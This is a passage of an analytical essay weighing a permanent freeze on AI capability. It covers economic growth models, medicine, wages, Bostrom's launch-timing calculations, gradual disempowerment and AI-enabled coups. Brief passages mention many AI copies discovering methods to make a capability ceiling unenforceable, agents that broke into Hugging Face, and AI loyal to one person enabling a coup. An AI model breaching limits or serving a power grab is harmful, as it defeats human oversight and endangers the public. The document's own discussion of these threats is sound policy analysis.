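None of these measures was meant to be permanent, and neither were the proposals in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* or the limits OpenAI suggested in November. The British and American bills have no end date, but they are not law. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent freeze either. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes using the time gained by a ban to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, in the hope that these people could then solve alignment.

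## Economy, science and medicine under a permanent ceiling

If a freeze held AI at its late-2026 level, the economy would keep changing for a long time, because most firms have barely begun to use existing AI. Once they caught up, growth would depend on how many people and machines did research, and on which jobs AI still couldn't do.

### Catching up with existing systems

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in any part of their business in the past two weeks. Between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By early October the share was 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated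 a higher recent average, 40.7 per cent, for firms with at least 250 employees.

In these figures, a firm that uses a chatbot once a fortnight counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses from August 2026 found that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The owners had attended the bank's training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

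Earlier technologies also took decades to spread. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly twenty years after the first public power stations opened, and only about half in 1919. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the order of work before they gained much from electricity. Firms don't need new buildings to use AI, so they may adopt it faster, but they still have to decide who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes.

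AI has gone furthest in the software industry, but even there most of the gain does not reach customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but released only 30 per cent more software. The number of new apps rose on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase.

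Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other code and decide what is worth releasing. Some of these bottlenecks would ease under a freeze as people gained experience. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. They doubled the number of changes they submitted, but only after each had used the tools for about nine months. The tools were improving over the same period, so practice may explain only part of the rise. The study also did not measure how useful the extra code was.

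These gains are becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent in early 2025. When it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR considers the new results unreliable.

Estimates for the whole economy vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent on his estimate and by about 7 per cent on theirs. Both estimates predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so the gain from fully using today's systems could well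 be larger.

### Weak links

An economy can have extremely good machines and still grow slowly if people have to do some essential part of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by two economists at Stanford, call these parts weak links. They ask what would happen if machines could do some group of tasks without limit and at no cost. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of the economy, total output would be multiplied by

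(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and doing some of them perfectly produces only a limited gain. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, based on studies of how firms substitute machines for labour.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it infinitely productive would add less than 1 per cent to output. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third, and automating all of it perfectly would add just under 20 per cent. The second result depends heavily on σ: output rises by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The calculation also holds other tasks fixed, so output would rise further if people who lost cognitive jobs moved into nursing or building work.

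A capability ceiling would make some of these weak links permanent. Jones and Tonetti studied a similar hypothetical case, in which Americans stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. They estimate that the private economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023, leaving productivity that year at less than half its actual level.

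That estimate is fragile. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks were automated in each decade, and a lower value of σ reduces the loss to 57 per cent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave a month earlier, attributes only "around half" of past growth to automation. A ceiling on AI would also be less severe than the freeze they imagine, because firms could keep automating tasks with permitted models and ordinary machines. The loss would become serious once firms ran out of tasks that these could handle.

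How soon that would happen is disputed. In a version of the model that continues the trends of the whole private economy, permanently leaving 3 per cent of tasks unautomated makes almost no difference for 75 years. Growth then drops towards the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In a second version, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and a permanent limit on automation becomes very costly within a few decades.

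Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on another of Jones's papers, finds the slower outcome more convincing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The evidence from software favours Jones so far, since Demirer and colleagues found strong bottlenecks in the industry that has automated fastest. But the tools they measured still needed human reviewers. More capable AI might do the reviewing too, but a freeze would prevent that.

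### Where long-run growth comes from

Over a century or more, living standards depend mainly on new ideas, such as better seeds, engines or vaccines. Once somebody has had an idea, everyone can use it, so a larger stock of ideas makes each person richer. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, published in the peer-reviewed *American Economic Review*, uses a simple equation for how that stock grows:

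growth of knowledge = *a* × (researchers)^λ × (knowledge)^(−β).

The left-hand side is the percentage by which knowledge grows each year, and *a* is a constant for how productive research is in general. λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth. λ is below 1 if researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the same number of researchers produces only an eighth as much growth once knowledge has doubled.

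The evidence that ideas get harder to find comes mostly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). For decades engineers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years, according to Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*. Their estimates imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1.

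Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth is the right standard, and the objection is fair. If a team adds the same amount of knowledge every year, its percentage growth falls even though it is no worse at research. But people who hope that living standards will keep doubling usually mean percentage growth, which requires a rising number of researchers.

This follows from the equation, because knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side stays constant. The number of researchers therefore has to increase fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If it increases by *n* per cent a year, knowledge eventually grows by λ*n*/β per cent a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth of 1 per cent a year needs 3 per cent more researchers every year, which doubles their number about every 23 years.

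If the number of researchers stays constant, knowledge keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, knowledge levels off, because each smaller generation faces harder problems than the last. Jones calculates that if productivity now grows by 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, income per person eventually stops rising at 60 to 90 per cent above today's level.

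That could happen. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and Jones cites 2019 figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy. Other changes could delay the effect for generations, such as educating the many talented people in poorer countries who have never had the chance to do research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on "finding new" Einsteins among them. But a country can make this gain only once, so it would not permanently offset a supply of researchers that shrinks with each generation.

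### AI as a research workforce

AI that can do a researcher's whole job adds to the number of researchers, and its effect on growth depends on how many copies people are allowed to run. The table applies the equation with λ = 1, β = 3 and knowledge initially growing by 1 per cent a year from human research alone. In the last two rows, AI begins with as much research capacity as all human researchers have today. The assumptions about AI are invented to show how the equation behaves.

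| Researchers | Income per person after 100 years, compared with today | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| People, growing by 1% a year | 1.8 times | 7.6 times |
| People, constant number | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| People, shrinking by 1% a year | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Shrinking by 1%, plus a fixed number of AI copies | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Shrinking by 1%, plus copies that grow by 3% a year | 2.8 times | 148 times |

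A fixed number of AI copies raises growth only temporarily. If they permanently double the research workforce, income ends up about 26 per cent higher than it would have been, but growth still slows year after year. They would also keep knowledge from levelling off when the human population shrinks, since they would go on working. If the number of copies keeps rising by 3 per cent a year, growth stays near 1 per cent a year even though no copy becomes more capable.

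People could not add copies at that rate forever. After 500 years there would be about three million times as many as at first. If people began with a million chips that each used as much power as an Nvidia H100, they would by then need more than a hundred times the energy the world uses now, unless chips became far more efficient. Still, a century or two of such growth would be very valuable.

The calculation assumes that AI can replace a researcher completely, which AI at the late-2026 level probably can't do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If people remain essential to research, adding more copies of the AI helps less and less, and a shrinking population would again stop growth, though at a higher level of income. Chen and colleagues tested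 automated researchers on work with a clear score to aim at and experiments that took half an hour, but much of biology has neither clear scores nor such quick experiments.

A government designing a freeze therefore has to decide whether to limit the number of copies as well as the capability of each one. Limiting copies would make the freeze safer. Many copies working together can do things that one copy can't, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face demonstrated, and a large enough number might discover training methods that make the ceiling unenforceable. But a limit would also give up most of the growth in the last row of the table. The yearly quota on new AI chips that Scher and colleagues consider would limit copies too, although the number could still grow faster than the quota allows for if models came to need fewer chips to run.

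A middle course would be to let the number of copies grow but control what they work on, allowing cancer research and forbidding AI research. That would keep more of the benefits, but inspectors would have to know what millions of copies were doing, which is much harder than counting chips. In a freeze meant to last centuries, how copies are limited probably matters more to living standards than whether the ceiling is a year's progress higher or lower.

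### Drugs and ageing

People who say a freeze would lead to more deaths most often point to medicine. According to a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, AI could help develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one, and a ban might block the tools people need to protect themselves. The effect of a ban would depend on whether medicine needs more general AI or could rely on specialised systems, which most proposed freezes would allow.

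Specialised systems have already achieved a lot. Biologists used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one then in the main scientific catalogue. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 molecules, then used it to search several thousand others for new antibiotics. The network picked out halicin, which killed some highly resistant bacteria in mice.

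Turning a promising molecule into a treatment is slower. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug prolongs life.

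Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at how drugs discovered with AI had done in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than is usual for the industry. Of the few that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug works against the disease, about 40 per cent passed, which is roughly normal. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at finding which part of the body's chemistry to change, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

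More general AI might help with that harder problem by combining evidence from across biology and proposing causes nobody had considered. Its proposals would still have to be tested in trials, which often take years because researchers must watch what happens to patients. Trials are a weak link with or without a freeze. Drug research has also followed the pattern that Bloom and colleagues describe. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Specialised AI could slow or reverse that decline for a time, but nobody has shown that it can do so indefinitely.

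The evidence on ageing is thinner. With little or no AI, researchers have made progress in animals. In 2009, American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice by roughly 10 per cent, even when treatment began late in life. More recent work has used specialised AI. In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues used neural networks to screen more than 800,000 compounds for drugs that kill worn-out cells, which accumulate with age. One of the candidates reduced the number of these cells in old mice. These results are good reason to expect that research would continue under a freeze, but weak evidence that it would succeed in people, because many treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

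For most of the period since 1840, life expectancy in the longest-lived country rose by about two and a half years a decade, without any help from AI. But Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990, and concluded that people will not live radically longer this century unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing. Nobody knows whether that requires superintelligence, so any estimate of how many deaths a freeze would fail to prevent is uncertain.

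Some versions of a freeze would stop even the specialised work. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. described a world in which narrow AI never advances much and people neither seek nor achieve much longer lives. H.F. later stopped believing that a permanent halt to technology was realistic. A freeze that strict would give up medical benefits for much weaker safety reasons, since a program that only predicts protein shapes cannot take control from anyone. It could still help somebody design a pathogen, which is a reason to restrict particular biological tools rather than all narrow AI.

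### Work and wages

AI that does part of a job can raise the pay for the rest of it. Suppose a clinic charges $100 a patient, and each patient needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of nursing. If people do both and the clinic has no other costs, it can pay them up to $50 an hour. If software takes over the paperwork for $10 a patient, the clinic can pay up to $90 for the hour of nursing. But if a machine can later do the nursing for $20 an hour, the clinic has no reason to pay a nurse more than that.

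Wages in this example almost double when machines do half the work and collapse when they can do all of it. A ceiling that kept machines from doing some essential work would preserve the higher wages. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers' share of total income falls to zero if machines come to do everything. If machines can never do some of the tasks, that share eventually rises towards 100 per cent, because the automated tasks become so cheap that they generate little income.

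A large share of income doesn't make workers rich if the economy stops growing. If automation had stopped in 1950, workers would have received nearly all income by 2023 instead of 58 per cent, but they would have earned less than they did because the economy would have been less than half as productive. Under a ceiling on AI, wages would probably rise while firms were still automating new tasks, then rise slowly with whatever growth remained.

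The example also assumes that clerks can become nurses and that competition makes the clinic share its savings with its staff, and neither is guaranteed. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs because of it and 5 per cent had added some. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found small firms about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. If that pattern continued, people who already had jobs would mostly keep them, and much of the harm would fall on people looking for a first job.

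A freeze would at least make it easier to plan. A student choosing a profession in 2026 can't tell what AI will be able to do by the time she qualifies. Under a stable ceiling, she could see which skills machines lacked and expect most of those skills to stay scarce, although people would keep finding better ways to use old models. Schools and pension systems would also have decades to adapt to a more slowly changing technology. People whose skills had lost their value would still need government help, since a freeze would not bring old jobs back.

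### How much depends on the level of the ceiling

Results from software development give some idea of what a lower ceiling would sacrifice. The autocomplete tools available in early 2023 raised developers' commits by about 40 per cent and their releases by about 10 per cent, while all the tools up to 2026 raised commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. A ceiling at the 2023 level would give up most of the extra code but only about 20 percentage points of extra released software. It would also force firms to abandon systems they now rely on, and models that weak would add little to research, no matter how many copies people ran.

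If AI capability stayed at its late-2026 level, firms would still have years of adoption ahead of them, and workers would keep doing many essential tasks. Long-run growth would still depend mostly on the number of human researchers, unless people found ways to get much more independent work out of permitted models.

With a ceiling just below superintelligence, AI could do nearly all research, so growth could continue for as long as people were free to add copies. Medicine would lose much less than under a lower ceiling. But wages would have little protection, because machines able to do almost any job would be legal, and people's incomes would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them. The case for limiting copies would also be strongest at this level, because many permitted systems working together might be able to do what the ceiling was meant to prevent.

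## What people alive today would lose and keep

The largest possible loss for people alive today under a freeze is years of life. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing. Superintelligence might prevent those deaths, or it might kill everyone much sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates when taking that risk would lengthen people's lives on average. He deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. This leaves out later generations, who might prefer a much longer delay.

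Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often make. The patient may die during the operation but is also likely to die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a freeze would do nothing directly to save them.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

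Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

A more general version includes the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching now is better for existing people on average if

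*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The table gives the highest risk that passes this test, based on Bostrom's figures. The second row assumes that superintelligence goes well but adds only 20 years of life, because ageing turns out to be hard to treat.

| Life expectancy after success | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
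| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Nobody knows whether 1,400 years is realistic, but the exact number matters little once it is large. At 400 years, the limit would still be 90 per cent. Whether people need superintelligence to live that long matters much more. Suppose ordinary research under a freeze has a one in four chance of defeating ageing in time for people now alive, and that they would then also live 1,400 years. Life expectancy under the freeze would be 0.25 × 1,400 + 0.75 × 40 = 380 years, and the limit would fall to 73 per cent. With an even chance, it would fall to 49 per cent.

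Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell before anyone launched superintelligence, and finds that longer delays would then make sense. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, which several readers of the paper thought a serious omission. The evidence from mice and from specialised AI is too thin to support an estimate. But anyone who supports a freeze has a strong reason to spend heavily on research into ageing, since success would prevent most of what people alive today would lose under a freeze.

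### If waiting makes AI safer

So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching. If safety research makes progress, people can also launch later at a lower risk. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. If people launch after *t* years, their life expectancy is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if people launch as soon as the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

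To see where this rule comes from, suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18 per cent, so the chance of a successful launch rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in forty. But in the model, one person in forty dies during that year. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

The table gives more of Bostrom's results, all for a world in which life after success is longer but no better.

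| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, it soon becomes acceptable, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting gains people almost nothing. When Bostrom lets the pace of research vary by phase, with a burst of progress once AGI exists, the best pause after that point is never much longer than six years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A freeze below the level of AGI would come before the stage at which he thinks a pause does the most good.

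The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. In it, everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that constant rate produces a life expectancy of 40 years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people face a low risk of death now and a much higher one later. If the rule above used the real death rate, the best delay in the example with a 20 per cent risk would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

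Age groups also have conflicting interests, which an average does not show. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so she loses very little by waiting a year. For an 80-year-old with cancer, a year's delay may remove the only chance of survival. Bostrom agrees that old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. He adds that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

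### When never launching is best

In the table above, never launching is best only when the risk is 99 per cent and research makes no progress. A world where alignment is never solved closely resembles that case, but an unsolved problem does not imply a 99 per cent risk.

A lack of progress on alignment is, on its own, a reason to launch sooner. If the risk is 50 per cent and will still be 50 per cent in a century, everyone alive today who waits will die without gaining any safety. People who learned that alignment was unsolvable would therefore lose their reason to wait, and on this model their choice between launching at once and never launching would depend on the size of the risk.

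The highest acceptable risk also depends heavily on how people value distant years of life. Economists often discount the future, which here means giving less weight to years of life that are further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, an expected 40 years of life is worth about 18 years lived today, and an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent (1 − 18.2/32.6).

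People may also be averse to risk. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising the amount of life to the power of 0.74, a typical value from studies in health economics, so that twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much. His tables cover seven levels of starting risk, so the following table uses his formulas to find the exact risk above which never launching is better if research makes no progress.

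| Assumptions | Life after success no better | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% discount rate | 61% | 80% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 72% |
| 5% discount rate | 32% | 66% |
| 3% discount rate and risk aversion | 35% | 61% |

With discounting, very slow progress in reducing the risk leads to much the same result as no progress. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay at a 3 per cent discount rate is 142 years, or 612 years if the risk starts at 80 per cent. Nobody alive today would live long enough to benefit, so for them these delays amount to a permanent freeze.

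Whether people should discount their own future lives at all is disputed. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to care less about a year of life merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth as much as one today. But people often neglect their distant futures, for instance by saving too little for old age. The figure for risk aversion is also uncertain, because it comes from studies of ordinary lifespans and Bostrom applies it to lives lasting centuries.

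A permanent freeze therefore benefits the average living person only if the risk is above a limit that ranges from about a third to nearly 100 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect almost certain death, put the risk above nearly all of these limits. Dalrymple, Greenblatt and Amodei gave estimates below all of them, but they were not estimating the danger of launching superintelligence after alignment research had permanently failed, which could be far higher.

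### How much extinction risk extra wealth would justify

Advanced AI could raise incomes as well as lengthen lives, and Jones considered both benefits in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes income grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year that people use it. People can stop at any time and keep the income they have gained, so they have to decide how long to continue.

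If each further year of AI adds 10 per cent to income and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, people should stop once a year of life is worth more to them than ten times a year's income. Jones estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks of death that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's income. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying.

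The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | How long to use AI | Income at the end, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
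| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

The acceptable risk of extinction falls from one in three in the first row to about one in twenty-five in the second. With γ at 2, wellbeing can never rise more than a sixth above its present level, however rich people become, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-time risk of extinction of at most one in seven.

Jones found that people should accept a much larger risk of AI catastrophe if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Someone who wants to stay alive has little reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying in an AI catastrophe, so a treatment that prevents cancer deaths can make up for some risk of catastrophe. People in rich countries therefore have a fairly weak case for gambling on superintelligence to raise their incomes, but a stronger one if it would cure diseases that nothing else could. A freeze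 at the late-2026 level would still allow some income growth, which would further reduce the financial loss.

Jones assumed that people could switch AI off and keep the benefits it had already brought, which may be impossible once superintelligence exists. In that case, the danger is better modelled as a single risk taken at launch than as a yearly risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compared such a one-off risk with the continuing danger from other causes. In that model, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and people who cared only about their own survival should accept even higher risks. This is a reason to worry about leaving the decision to a small group of ageing executives or politicians, who may accept more risk than is rational for humanity.

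### What people care about besides their own lifespans

The 97 per cent figure drew the sharpest criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the probability that everyone does. One reader pointed out that a machine certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live 1,400 years would then pass the same test, though almost everyone would call using it an atrocity. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the original gamble is even worse, because it would usually leave no survivors to rebuild.

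Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that life expectancy rises up to that level of risk under the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That is a fair answer to the comparison with murder, but it does not address the point about survivors, which falls outside a model that counts only people who already exist.

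The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not written. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining it, and that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users.

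His answer about children and parents works only if the question is when to launch. If the launch kills everyone, a child of five loses many more years than a parent of eighty. The wish for humanity to survive is harder to set aside, though its effect depends on how strong it is. Suppose a woman cares about humanity's survival as much as she cares about living out her remaining 40 years. Without discounting, the highest risk she should accept falls only from 97 to 94 per cent, because the possible gain of 1,400 years outweighs everything else. At a 3 per cent discount rate, it falls from 44 to 28 per cent.

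This concern varies with how psychologists ask about it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber reported in 2019 that most people, when asked simply, did not think human extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity. About three-quarters did once the researchers told them that, if some people survived, their descendants would have a very long and good future. Either answer could reasonably count as what people want.

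The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20 per cent chance of death, or even 1 per cent, in return for living to 1,000, and he rejects the paternalism of overriding them for their own good. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, since a surgeon needs the patient's permission and cannot operate on eight billion people because some of them want it.

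In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that he meant his analysis to inform whoever makes the choice, not to settle who that should be. Häggström finds this too convenient, since politicians and executives may take the conclusion and ignore the qualifications. The demand for consent is still a good one. It also applies, less strongly, to a permanent freeze, which would deny dying people a possible cure whether or not they agreed.

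Bostrom's calculation also treats every failure as instant death for everyone. Some failures might leave many people alive, which he says would raise the acceptable risk further. Others might leave people in conditions worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the machines. These outcomes would have negative value, and even a modest chance of them would lower every acceptable-risk limit in the tables.

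### Losing influence to AI that works as intended

Some reasons to forgo superintelligence would remain even if developers could align it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, presents one of the most developed. It argues that large institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling.

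The argument covers three parts of society.

- **The economy.** Companies need workers, and they need customers who earn wages. If machines do the work, people have less to bargain with and less to spend, and companies gain more by serving other companies and their machines.
- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so citizens can put pressure on them by striking or refusing to cooperate. A government that taxes automated companies and relies on automated police can ignore them more safely.
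- **Culture.** People create and pass on ideas, so ideas that badly harm their followers tend to lose support. AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, and nothing would then tie a successful idea to human wellbeing.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could pay for campaigns against the laws that protect workers, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue would have little reason to resist. Each decision could be sensible for the person who makes it. A manager who keeps her staff loses business to a competitor who replaces his, even if both would prefer that nobody replaced their staff.

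Many states that live on oil revenue depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has shared the proceeds widely. This is some evidence that strong institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage, at least when people still staff the police, the courts and the civil service. Aligned AI might also warn people that they were losing influence and help them design protections, but they would need to agree on those protections while they still had the power to impose them.

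A small group seizing power is a faster version of the same danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Taking over a country has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines that reliably obeyed the plotters would remove that obstacle, and the head of a government or company could have them built to be loyal to one person. Progress on alignment would make this easier, because it would make AI do what its controllers intend, whoever they are.

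These arguments support a different kind of freeze than fear of misalignment does. People keep their influence as long as others need their work, so the ceiling has to be low enough that their work is still needed. A ceiling at the late-2026 level would mostly achieve this, but under a ceiling just below superintelligence, most of the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen. The people who enforce a freeze could also become the small group that seizes power.

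The arguments also support a delay more strongly than a permanent ban. A country might use twenty years to spread ownership of AI companies, strengthen its courts and require human consent for the use of force. If those measures worked, this reason for restraint would weaken. But if alignment were still unsolved, people would still have an independent reason to continue the freeze.

### Purpose in a world without necessary work

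Another worry is that people would have nothing worthwhile to do. Someone who teaches, cures patients or raises children usually believes it matters whether she does it well. If a machine could do it better, she might carry on, but only as a hobby.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom takes this worry further than most critics of AI do. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all paid work, from deep redundancy, in which they make most other effort unnecessary too. People rich enough not to work still exercise to stay healthy, study to understand things, and choose presents for their friends. With sufficiently advanced technology, a drug could keep them fit, a device could give them the knowledge, and a machine could choose a better present.

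He still thinks life in such a world could be very good. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they accept rules that make it hard to get a ball into a hole. Some purposes would also survive because they require a particular person. A machine can't keep a promise you made or mourn your mother on your behalf, and a friend may value your company even though a machine would be wittier.

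Häggström suspects that most readers of the book will find its scenarios repellent. Their reaction deserves some weight because they would have to live there, but people are poor at predicting how they will feel in unfamiliar circumstances. Evidence from people without jobs is mixed. Unemployment makes people much less satisfied with their lives, and lost income explains only part of the drop. But Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired, although they still had no work. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, which would matter less in a society where nobody was expected to work.

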